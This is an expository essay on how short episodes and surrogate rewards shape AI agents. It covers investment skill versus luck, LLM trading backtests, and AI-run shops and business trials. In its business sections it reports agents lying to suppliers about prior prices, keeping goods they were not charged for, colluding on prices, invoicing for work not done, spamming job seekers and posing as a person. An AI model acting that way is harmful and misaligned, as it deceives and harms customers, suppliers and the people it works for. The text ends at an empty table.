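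A human advertiser might occasionally make this mistake by accident, but training an agent to get clicks favors such advertisements. The risk grows with the number of options, as it does with the plans that an operator overrates. Suppose one in 500 possible treatments scores extremely well on the surrogate but does harm by another route. Someone who compares five treatments has about a 1% chance of including one of these. An agent that compares 2,000 has a 98% chance, and will pick the harmful one if it scores highest.

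Optimisation can also push the measurements beyond anything in the old records. The index is trustworthy only for combinations of measurements and background that the records cover. If no past patient's blood pressure fell by 60 points, the records do not show what happens to such patients, and an index that is a simple weighted sum will extend the old trend to them.

Adding measurements makes the surrogate harder to exploit. If the advertiser also counts the time people spend on its website, a misleading advertisement will look much less successful. But the agent can then search for advertisements that raise both numbers without raising sales.

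Optimising a surrogate index can still work when the agent has few ways to raise the index without improving the long-term outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares policies for choosing which customers a company should target. A policy based on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue did better than the company's existing practice, while one based on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on it. A targeting policy can only choose who receives a treatment the company already offers, so it can't invent a new treatment that raises the index but not long-term revenue.

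If an episodic agent's reward depends on a measured surrogate, the episode must last until the surrogate has been measured. In the job-training example, the index needed about 18 months of results to become accurate. An agent rewarded on those results would have an incentive to influence events, including the measurements themselves, throughout that period. With only three months of results, the estimated effect would have been 1.1 percentage points instead of 6.1. A designer who wants a reward on the first day has to ask an overseer to forecast the surrogate, which brings back the problems of approval and adds any error in the surrogate itself.

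The designer can keep some early measurements out of the reward and use them to check the agent's work. They may expose a misleading advertisement or a dangerous drug before the final results arrive. The final results can also improve the index for later episodes. But if the held-back measurements also fail to reveal a problem, nobody will discover it until the final results arrive. In a programme like Riverside's, that could take nine years, during which the agent could keep proposing treatments that exploit the same fault.

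## Investment and the time needed to tell skill from luck

An investment eventually gets a clear score in money, which a new drug or a research programme may never get. But the score is noisy as well as late, so a fund manager who beats the market for five years may be skilled or just lucky. The time needed to tell which depends largely on how many separate decisions the manager makes each year, and that number varies widely between kinds of investing.

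### Sixteen years to detect a good manager

Investors usually compare a manager's return with a benchmark, such as an index of the whole stock market. The gap between the two is the excess return. The information ratio, as Szudejko (2018) defines it, is the excess return divided by the tracking error, which measures how much the excess return varies:

IR = average yearly excess return / standard deviation of yearly excess return

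A manager who beats the benchmark by 2 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has an information ratio of 0.5. That is good by professional standards. Over T years the luck partly cancels out, and the evidence of skill grows with the square root of time:

t = IR × √T

A manager with no skill has only about a 2% chance of getting a t-statistic above 2, so researchers often use 2 as the threshold for taking a result seriously. The t-statistic reaches 2 after 16 years if the ratio is 0.5, and after 100 years if it is 0.2.

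Even these figures are optimistic. They give the time at which a skilled manager's expected t-statistic reaches 2, so about half of such managers would still be below 2 at that point. The manager with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 32 years for an 80% chance of passing the threshold. Among 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 will pass it by luck.

Measuring the returns of the same investments more often does not give a better estimate of their average return, as Korteweg and Sørensen (2017) note in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*. If a year's return is split into 250 daily returns, each is so much noisier relative to the skill in it that the t-statistic stays the same. An agent rewarded every day for changes in the price of a ten-year investment would therefore get many more rewards but hardly any more information about its skill.

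### Grinold's law

Making more decisions does help. In 1989 Richard Grinold proposed what investors call the fundamental law of active management:

IR = IC × √BR

IC, the information coefficient, is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the actual returns. BR, the breadth, is the number of independent bets per year. On simple bets about whether a price will rise or fall, an IC of 0.05 means being right 52.5% of the time. A manager can profit from an edge this small by making many bets.

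Combining the two formulas gives the number of years until t reaches 2:

T = 4 / (IC² × BR)

| Investor | Skill (IC) | Independent bets a year | Information ratio | Time to reach t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock picker | 0.05 | 100 | 0.5 | 16 years |
| Fast trader | 0.05 | 10,000 | 5 | About two months |
| Venture fund | 0.1 | 3 | 0.17 | About 133 years |

The stock picker and the fast trader both need 1,600 bets. The venture fund, which buys stakes in young companies, needs 400 because its forecasts are twice as good, but it makes three bets a year. The last few bets would also take up to ten years to produce results.

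Fast trading therefore suits short episodes. An agent can start the day with cash, make 40 bets and sell everything before the market closes. Its reward is then final because later prices can't affect it. After about 40 such days, its skill should be visible. On the same timescale, a venture agent's reward would have to come from someone's opinion of its choice of investment.

The formula counts only independent bets. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, then N bets are worth roughly

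N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1 between bets, the stock picker's 100 bets are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the time needed to tell skill from luck rises from 16 years to about 174. The fast trader is even more sensitive, since a correlation of just 0.001 makes 10,000 bets equivalent to about 900 and raises the time needed from two months to almost two years.

Skill also tends to fall as breadth increases. *Equity Optimization IV*, which calls Grinold's formula one of the most misused in investment, argues that investors have to weigh the quality of their information against its quantity. An investor who goes from 100 bets to 10,000 will probably know less about each one.

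### Thirty per cent of funds looked skilled

Skill is about as hard to tell from luck in the records of real funds as the arithmetic suggests. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied 3,156 funds that invested mainly in US shares between 1984 and 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha, which is its average return minus what a passive investor would have earned from the same exposure to the market and to styles such as small companies. Before costs, the alphas of all active investors must cancel out, because one can beat the market only at another's expense.

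To see what luck alone could produce, they subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, creating imaginary funds with the same ups and downs but a true alpha of zero. They then redrew the 273 months at random 10,000 times and compared the results with those of the real funds.

After costs, about 30% of the real funds had a positive alpha, but Fama and French concluded that most of these were lucky. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample. Every simulated manager had just enough skill to cover costs, yet the funds at that rank did even better in about 90% of the simulations. Only the top 3% or so of real funds did about as well as simulated funds of the same rank.

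Some managers seemed to have skill before costs. Fama and French estimated that true alphas before expenses had a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. Fund records averaged about nine years, and the standard errors of their alphas averaged about 3.4% a year, nearly three times that standard deviation.

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, showed that this test can miss real skill. The random redrawing sometimes leaves a short-lived fund with very few months of data, which makes extreme results too common in the simulations and real skill harder to detect. An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues found skill too easily. With corrected methods, the evidence for skill falls somewhere between the two sets of results.

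### Venture firms and their first five funds

Differences in skill seem to be larger in private equity, which includes venture funds and funds that buy whole companies. Korteweg and Sørensen estimated that the expected returns of firms in the top and bottom quarters differ by 7 to 8 percentage points a year. But an investor would need to see 25 or more of a venture firm's past funds to tell with reasonable certainty that it belongs in the top quarter. A firm that starts a new fund every three to five years would begin its 25th roughly 70 to 120 years after its first.

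About 95% of the venture firms in the data ran five or fewer funds. A firm whose first five funds put it in the top quarter has a 37% chance of really belonging there, compared with 25% for a firm picked at random. After 50 funds, more than any firm has ever run, the chance would be only 53%.

Overlap between funds makes a firm's record look more consistent than it is. A firm usually starts its next fund years before the last one ends, so the same boom or crash affects both. Korteweg and Sørensen attribute about 44% of the apparent link between the returns of a firm's successive private equity funds to this overlap.

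Investors can't wait for a fund's final results before deciding whether to back the firm's next one, because firms ask for new money partway through a fund's life. At that point, the fund's value depends largely on estimates of what its companies are worth. In *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023) examined 1,408 American venture funds. When a firm's previous fund finished in the top quarter, its next one did too 45.1% of the time. When the previous fund was in the top quarter on the interim figures, the next one finished there only 33.5% of the time.

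Interim valuations are a rather poor surrogate for final performance. Among funds that bought whole companies, only 54% of those in the top quarter when their firm raised its next fund finished there, and Harris and colleagues found a similar pattern for venture funds. Firms also tend to raise money when their figures look good. Only 11% of the venture funds with a known predecessor were raised while that predecessor was in the bottom quarter. An agent rewarded on interim valuations would have the same reason to seek evaluation when its figures look good.

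The two studies are compatible. Researchers with data on hundreds of firms can establish that skill exists, while an investor looking at one firm's record still can't tell whether that firm has it. This also limits what an agent loses by working in short episodes, since it would learn very little by waiting ten years for the results of a few venture investments. Human investors have the same problem. One AI system that advised many funds could make 400 investments in a single year, but they would share the same market conditions.

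### Backtests and their errors

Investors have decades of detailed records, which most research teams lack. A backtest runs a strategy on past prices as if the investor had used it at the time.

Developers can overfit to past data by finding patterns that were only luck. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 worthless strategies on the same ten years of data. If their results are independent, the best will have a t-statistic of about 3.2 and an information ratio of about 1, twice that of the good manager above. Training an agent on old prices is also a search for the best-performing strategy, usually among far more than 1,000. Developers usually keep some years back for a final test, but they can use that data only a few times before it becomes part of the search.

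A backtest can also use information that was not yet available at the time of a trade. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built a backtest for language models and measured the effect of such errors. One simple rule bought a company's shares for a day after good news and bet against them after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But many of the headlines came out after the market had closed, so the rule traded at prices from before the news. When Wang used each headline only from its time of publication, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

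The choice of companies can also leak information about the future. Wang's 56 large companies, held in equal amounts, would have gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the main American index. They did so well partly because Wang chose companies that are large today, and nobody in 2020 knew which those would be.

### Models that already know the answer

Language models add another leak, since their training data may include what happened next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. Its ranking of the shares had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero. Even a correlation of 0.05 can be valuable if it comes from real forecasting skill, so a faint memory of the outcomes could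 hide whether a model has any such skill.

Researchers can mask names and dates, but this doesn't remove every clue. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares rose about 318% in a day after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. A model that has read about the episode might recognise it from the headline alone.

The safest course is to test a model only on events after its training data ends, but this leaves a short period to test on. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites research in which most published trading agents based on language models failed to beat simple alternatives when tested on events after that date. The method suits questions that resolve quickly. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a test that poses questions as of 1 July 2026, lets agents search only earlier material, and scores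 them immediately because the answers are now known. Testing ten-year investments this way would require a model whose training data ended at least ten years ago.

### Picking founders from anonymous profiles

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) applied masking to start-ups. Nine language models received the education and career histories of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. The models had to pick out the 9% whose companies later sold or went public for more than $500 million, or raised that much.

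Of the founders GPT-4o picked, 29.1% had succeeded. The figure was 45.8% when the researchers hid only the founder's name, and they suspect most of the difference came from the model recognising people. Of the founders DeepSeek-V3 picked, 59.1% had succeeded, but it found only 3% of all the successful founders.

In the real world, about 1.9% of comparable start-ups succeed on this definition, compared with 5.6% of those picked by leading venture firms. If GPT-4o kept the same rates of hits and false alarms at the lower base rate of 1.9%, about 7% of its picks would succeed, slightly more than the leading firms achieve. But Chen, Ternasky and colleagues caution that venture firms choose from different companies and have to compete for the best ones. The profiles also state each founder's industry, and a model trained in the 2020s has information about which industries did well in the 2010s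 that an investor in 2012 lacked.

A live test avoids that problem but must rely on an early score. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) uses 196 start-ups that joined the accelerator Y Combinator together and pitch to investors about three months later. The score combines early business results, such as revenue, with the number of Google results that mention the company. The top 20 in a simple forecast based on earlier Google mentions included 14 of the eventual top 20.

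Only 11 companies had disclosed business results, so for nearly all the others the test amounts to predicting later publicity from earlier publicity. The forecast included six of those 11, whereas random picks would have included about one. Benhenda has not yet tested a language model this way, and the important results will take another seven to ten years.

### Language models in live markets

Live trading also rules out leaks, because the outcomes have not happened yet when the model trades. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), *AI-Trader* (2025) and *When Agents Trade* (2025) all describe tests in which language models trade as prices and news arrive. The first ran for 50 days, and the third had been running for two months at publication. Over 50 trading days, t reaches 2 only with an information ratio of about 4.5, nine times that of a good manager. Such tests could detect an extraordinary fast trader,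 but they would provide almost no evidence of whether a typical good investor has skill.

The largest live record comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), which followed 3,505 agents for 21 days as they traded novelty cryptocurrencies with their users' real money. Only 16.2% finished with a profit, and the median agent lost about half its starting money. Fees of 2.3% per trade would have hurt any active trader.

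The thousands of agents all used the same model, and 1,544 of them bought the same token within a single hour, so their bets were not independent.

A second group of agents, which traded mostly with pretend money from June to August 2026, lost $217,000 in the first seven weeks and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. In the last four days that Barton and colleagues examined, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human traders on the same exchange.

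A few months of high returns are weak evidence of skill. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated trading account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the main American index gained 14.4%. If the account's excess return had a yearly standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for a concentrated portfolio, a lead of 20 points after five and a half months would give a t-statistic of only about 1.2. The account was also running on fixed fallback rules, so its return can't be used to judge a language model's skill.

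Wang's backtest is more precise because it can repeat the same period. Six small and mid-size models made 91 runs through markets from 2020, 2022 and 2026, and none had an alpha clearly different from zero. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model would be very unreliable.

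In a single run of about a year, the standard error of alpha was about 7.2% a year. At that precision, an agent with a true alpha of 1.25%, well above most of Fama and French's funds, would need about 130 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Wang got more information by scoring each of 9,101 purchases and sales over the following five days. On average they trailed the index by 0.10%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. The models' choices were also no better than random picks from the same industry, though stronger models might do better.

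Weeks or months are long enough to show how an agent behaves. Barton and colleagues found that their second group typically borrowed enough to hold positions five times as large as their own capital, whether the market was calm or volatile. In Wang's tests, an instruction to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain cut one model's shareholdings by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons. An overseer can check and reward such discipline within a short episode, without knowing whether the agent picks good investments.

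## Running a business in simulation and in the world

A shopkeeper knows the day's sales every evening, and so gets feedback much sooner than a venture investor. But the shopkeeper has to buy stock before selling it, and some decisions, such as where to open, last for years. Since 2025 researchers have put AI agents in charge of simulated shops and then real ones. The results give some idea of how well an agent can run a business when feedback is quick.

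### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent used a real search engine to look for wholesalers, ordered goods by email, set prices and told a helper agent when to restock. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies.

The customers were a formula. For each product, GPT-4o estimated a normal price, the daily sales at that price and how strongly sales would respond to a change in it. Each day's sales were then roughly

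sales = normal sales × price effect × weekday, month and weather effects × variety effect

with some random noise. Suppose a drink sells 10 cans a day at $2, and sales fall by 2% for every 1% rise in price. At $2.20 the machine would sell 8.

A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and took 5 to 10 hours of real time. The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. Sonnet's results varied widely, and in one run it sold nothing.

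Most breakdowns began with a trivial mistake. The agent assumed that an order had arrived on the morning of its expected delivery date, but the goods came later that day. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A full memory does not seem to have caused the breakdowns, since Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up.

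Later models rarely depend on such luck. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, simulates a full year and adds suppliers who try to cheat, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads its rankings with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and that its computing fees for a simulated year were $104, compared with $810 for Astra.

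### What unsold stock is worth

The new version counts only the bank balance at the end of the year. An unsold can adds nothing to the score, so an agent should stop restocking in the last few weeks. A real owner who did this would start the next year with an empty machine.

Shorter episodes make the problem worse. If an agent's episode lasts one day and its reward is the change in its cash, buying stock for tomorrow always lowers the reward, so it will never place an order. Counting stock at its purchase price, as the original benchmark did, removes the penalty, and counting it at its likely sale price gives the agent a reason to order.

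Accountants have used early valuations like these for centuries. They work well for cans of cola, because the owner knows what similar cans sold for last week, but much less well for a brand or a research project, whose value may take years to appear.

*CEO-Bench*, a simulation from Princeton University, includes more of these slow decisions. The agent runs a start-up for 500 days with $1 million, choosing prices, budgets and research projects each week. It can't see what its 26 customer groups want and has to infer this from sales, complaints and cancellations. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026) reports that most models failed to keep their original $1 million, while the best run, by Claude Fable 5, ended with $47 million.

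### What a simulation leaves out

At GPT-6 Sol's price, a thousand simulated years of vending would cost about $104,000, and they could all run at once. Unlike in a real shop, an agent could go bankrupt in hundreds of different ways and learn from each, much as OpenAI Five learned Dota 2.

But an agent trained in the original Vending-Bench would learn GPT-4o's estimate of how the soft-drinks market behaves. So a simulation is also a form of early judgement, because its builder has to predict how the world will respond to the agent.

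Reputation is one of the harder things to forecast. In the original sales formula, customers who found the machine empty last week buy as much as usual this week. Suppliers also seem easy to fool. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Real suppliers might exchange information, refuse further orders or sue.

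Rivals are easier to include. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 there, 27% less than it made alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. These rivals adapt, but they all run the same kind of machine and can't open a different business nearby, such as a supermarket.

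The ability to start again also changes which risks are worth taking. A simulated bankruptcy costs the agent at most its $500, and the next run begins with another $500. A gamble that ruins the business four times out of five can therefore have the best average score, although a real owner could take it only once.

Markets can also change permanently in ways a simulation's builder did not foresee. A simulation of video rental built from 1997 records could have included price wars and bad weather, but probably not the streaming services that later replaced most of the shops.

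### Claude's shop in an office

*Project Vend* describes a test in which Andon Labs and Anthropic also had an agent run a real shop. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge and some baskets of goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and prices and talked to customers over Slack. People from Andon Labs did the physical work and acted as the wholesaler.

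The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal, others wanted cubes too, and Claudius sold a large batch for less than it had paid. For a day or so, it also claimed to be a person who could deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

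Quick feedback didn't stop Claudius from repeating mistakes. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. The model was not retrained on its sales and conversations, so it could learn from them only through its notes and the text in its context window.

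Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports a second phase, in which the company switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure of researching the price and delivery time before making an offer. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

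Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the boss approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite its boss, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Designs like MONA could have this problem too, since an overseer that shares an agent's blind spots will approve many of its mistakes.

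People still had to stack the shelves and get the agents out of bad deals, including an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 law. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which probably helped the figures. A separate machine at the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

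### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

People chose the kind of business in Project Vend, but newer trials have left that choice to the agent. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers cancelled the invoices. Another collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers and sent them so much spam that a recipient complained publicly. Such methods could ruin a company's reputation, but most of that damage would come after the 72 hours ended.

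Andon Labs ran a more restricted trial, MMM-Bench, in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses together made 12 sales and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

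GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. Andon Labs thought this calculation was based more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). But the strategy was also sensible for a 77-hour trial, because the costs of advertising and setting up a business all fell within the trial, while any customers who came back in January would not have counted.

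Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203. Its five businesses show how hard it is to choose between ideas on early evidence. The one selling same-day funeral programmes had the highest revenue, $338 from two sales, but also the largest loss, $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Another, which prepared energy reports for builders, brought in $316 from four sales and lost $134. The funeral business ranks higher on revenue and the energy business on profit, and six sales are too few to forecast a year of either measure.

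### Operating a business and choosing its direction

These trials combine two kinds of decision that produce very different amounts of feedback. Operating a business means repeating similar decisions about prices, orders and staff. An owner can try a new price for a while, compare sales and change it back.

Even testing a price change can take months in a small business. Suppose a café has 10 purchases a day and a cheaper menu would raise this to 12. With ordinary random variation, the owner would need about 43 days on each menu for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A café with 100 purchases a day would need only four or five days on each menu to detect the same percentage increase. An agent that managed many similar shops could learn faster by trying different prices in different shops.

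Choosing a direction means deciding what to sell, to whom and where. Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 with an AI manager, Luna, a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. Luna gets feedback every day on the stock and the prices. But the company can test only once whether that street needed such a shop, and it has no identical street where it made a different choice for comparison. By September the shop was losing money, though Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reports that the staff were satisfied. The losses could come from the location, the goods, the manager or a slow start.

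An agent trained on short episodes could therefore learn much of the work of operating a business from its own results, provided the designer values unsold stock sensibly. Someone would still have to choose the direction of the business based on a forecast. GPT-6 Astra leads the benchmark rankings for running an existing business, while its successor sold nothing when it had to invent one. This is only weak evidence that the two tasks differ in this way, because the models, time limits and rules also differed.

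### Companies with quarterly targets

Human managers also work in something like short episodes. Companies listed on American stock exchanges report their profits every three months, and analysts' forecasts of those profits become targets. In 2005 John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal published *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, a survey of 401 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target. About 55% said they would delay a new project, even if that reduced the company's value somewhat.

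Accounting rules help explain the temptation to cut research. American companies generally have to count research spending as an expense immediately, although its benefits come years later. A cut therefore raises this quarter's profit by the full amount, just as not buying inventory raises the reward of an agent judged only on its cash.

The executives were answering hypothetical questions, so Stephen Terry looked at what companies did. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) compares companies that narrowly met analysts' forecasts with those that narrowly missed them. Research spending grew more slowly among those that had met the forecast, as one would expect if some had cut research to meet it. In Terry's model of the whole economy, short-termism lowers growth by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point a year, which is small in any one year but adds up over decades.

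Other evidence suggests that investors do value long-term work. Su Han Chan, John Martin and John Kensinger (1990) studied 95 announcements of increased research spending and found that share prices rose on average, even when the company's profits had fallen. The rise came from high-technology companies, while prices tended to fall for low-technology ones. Steven Kaplan (2018) pointed out that critics had been warning about short-termism for decades. He argued that if they were right, companies' profits should have suffered by then, but American profits were close to record levels. High profits can also come from weak competition, though, so they don't prove that companies invest enough.

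Both sides can be partly right because managers get two kinds of reward. A bonus for meeting a quarterly target depends on that quarter's results. A share price is a forecast of the company's future, much like approval from a prediction market, and it can reward a manager today for research that will pay off in ten years. But a manager who can sell soon may care only about the forecast on the day of the sale. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017) found that research spending grew more slowly when chief executives would soon be free to sell more of their shares.

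Managers with short-term targets may also want to keep their jobs for years, protect their reputations or see the company do well. An episodic agent has none of these reasons to consider anything beyond its target, so evidence from human managers may understate how much a badly chosen short-term reward would distort its behavior.

### Paying for a strategy in stages

Investors often limit how much they lose on a bad forecast by releasing money in stages. A new company might get enough to build a prototype, more if the prototype works, and more once it has paying customers. Paul Gompers (1995) studied 794 companies backed by venture capital and found that investors checked on them more often in industries with few physical assets and heavy research spending, where outsiders have the most trouble judging a company.

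Funding a business in stages turns one long bet into a series of shorter ones, each with its own test. Suppose a business costs $10 million to build and has a 10% chance of being worth $80 million, and is otherwise worth nothing. An investor who pays for it all at once loses $2 million on average. Now suppose the first $1 million pays for a trial that 90% of good ideas pass, and the investor stops if the trial fails.

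| Trial | Bad ideas that pass | Good ideas among those that pass | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 10% | −$2.0 million |
| Informative | 20% | 33% | +$3.8 million |
| Easy to pass | 80% | 11% | −$1.1 million |

The informative trial makes the investment worthwhile, even though two-thirds of the ideas that pass it will fail. The investor still has to wait years to find out which ones, and gains mainly by spending less on ideas that fail. If an agent learns to make bad ideas pass the trial, most of that saving disappears.

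A milestone can also mislead when nobody is trying to game it. In spring 2026 Andon Labs put an AI called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, and after two weeks PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that running the AI often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. Early customers may have come for the novelty of an AI-run café, and a count of sales could not show which of them would become regulars.

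The opposite mistake is to stop a good business because it is slow to make a profit. Amazon opened its online shop in 1995 and made its first full-year profit in 2003. An investor who insisted on a profit within five years would have abandoned it. Its backers relied on other signs, such as sales growth, but many internet companies that also grew quickly in the late 1990s went bankrupt.

Some strategies can't be divided this way. A restaurant chain can try a new menu in one town before changing it elsewhere, but a company building a chip factory gets almost nothing from half a factory and has to commit most of the money before it can sell any chips.

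## Persuasion campaigns and effects that appear months later

Companies advertise to increase later sales, and political campaigns want votes on election day. Both can find out within minutes whether a message changed someone's opinion by asking them, but that person may change their mind again before they shop or vote, and people don't always act on their opinions. Researchers therefore distinguish three outcomes: what people think right after a message, what they think months later, and what they do.

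### Early contact with voters

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on letters, calls, visits and advertisements from American campaigns with nine studies of their own. Contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of about zero on which candidate people supported. Their best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

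Campaigns had more success when they contacted voters long before the election and surveyed them soon after that contact. Four of the experiments also checked whether the effect lasted, and three of those tested the same kind of contact again closer to the election. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
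|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Home visits, Ohio senator | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Home visits, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are clearly different from zero. A campaign that relied on an early test would therefore wrongly expect the voters it had persuaded to stay persuaded, and the same message to work again in the final weeks.

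Kalla and Broockman think late contact fails because voters have already heard the arguments and most of them follow their party. This fits their evidence from ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow and contact moved votes by about 3 points on average.

These experiments mostly tested the effect of one extra contact, so they can't show what a whole campaign achieves, since many effects too small to detect could add up. They also don't measure the effects of candidates' positions or the news coverage those positions attract. Their findings concern persuasion, not turnout. In North Carolina, visits from the organisation that worked with Kalla and Broockman raised turnout by nearly two percentage points.

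### Ten minutes on a doorstep

Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, studied whether canvassers in Miami could reduce voters' prejudice against transgender people. According to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters. Voters were randomly assigned to a conversation of about ten minutes on this subject or one about recycling. The first group expressed less prejudice afterwards, and the difference was still there three months later.

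The finding mattered partly because *Science* had retracted an earlier study of similar conversations in 2015, when its lead author could not produce the original data. Broockman and Kalla's experiment shows that a single short conversation can have a lasting effect on attitudes, which a campaign might have doubted after the election experiments. They measured those attitudes in surveys, so the experiment doesn't show how the voters later treated transgender people.

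### Conversations with AI

The first large test of whether conversations with AI have lasting effects gave a similarly encouraging result. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk with GPT-4 Turbo. In the first of their two main experiments, conversations averaging 8.4 minutes lowered belief by 16.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with conversations about something else. Ten days and two months later, belief had not changed significantly from its level just after the conversation. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

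Political opinions have proved less stable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults in total. In the first, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions on political issues by about 10 points, and 36–42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in the 2024 American presidential election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that over 2,300 people took part and supporters of the other candidate moved by about 2 to 4 points out of 100. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study.

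Changes in how people feel about others can fade even faster. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,104 Democrats talked with a chatbot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made participants about 10 points warmer towards them, but roughly a third of that effect remained after a week.

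Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest follow-up so far, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

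| Study of AI conversation | Subject | Immediate effect (points) | Time to follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
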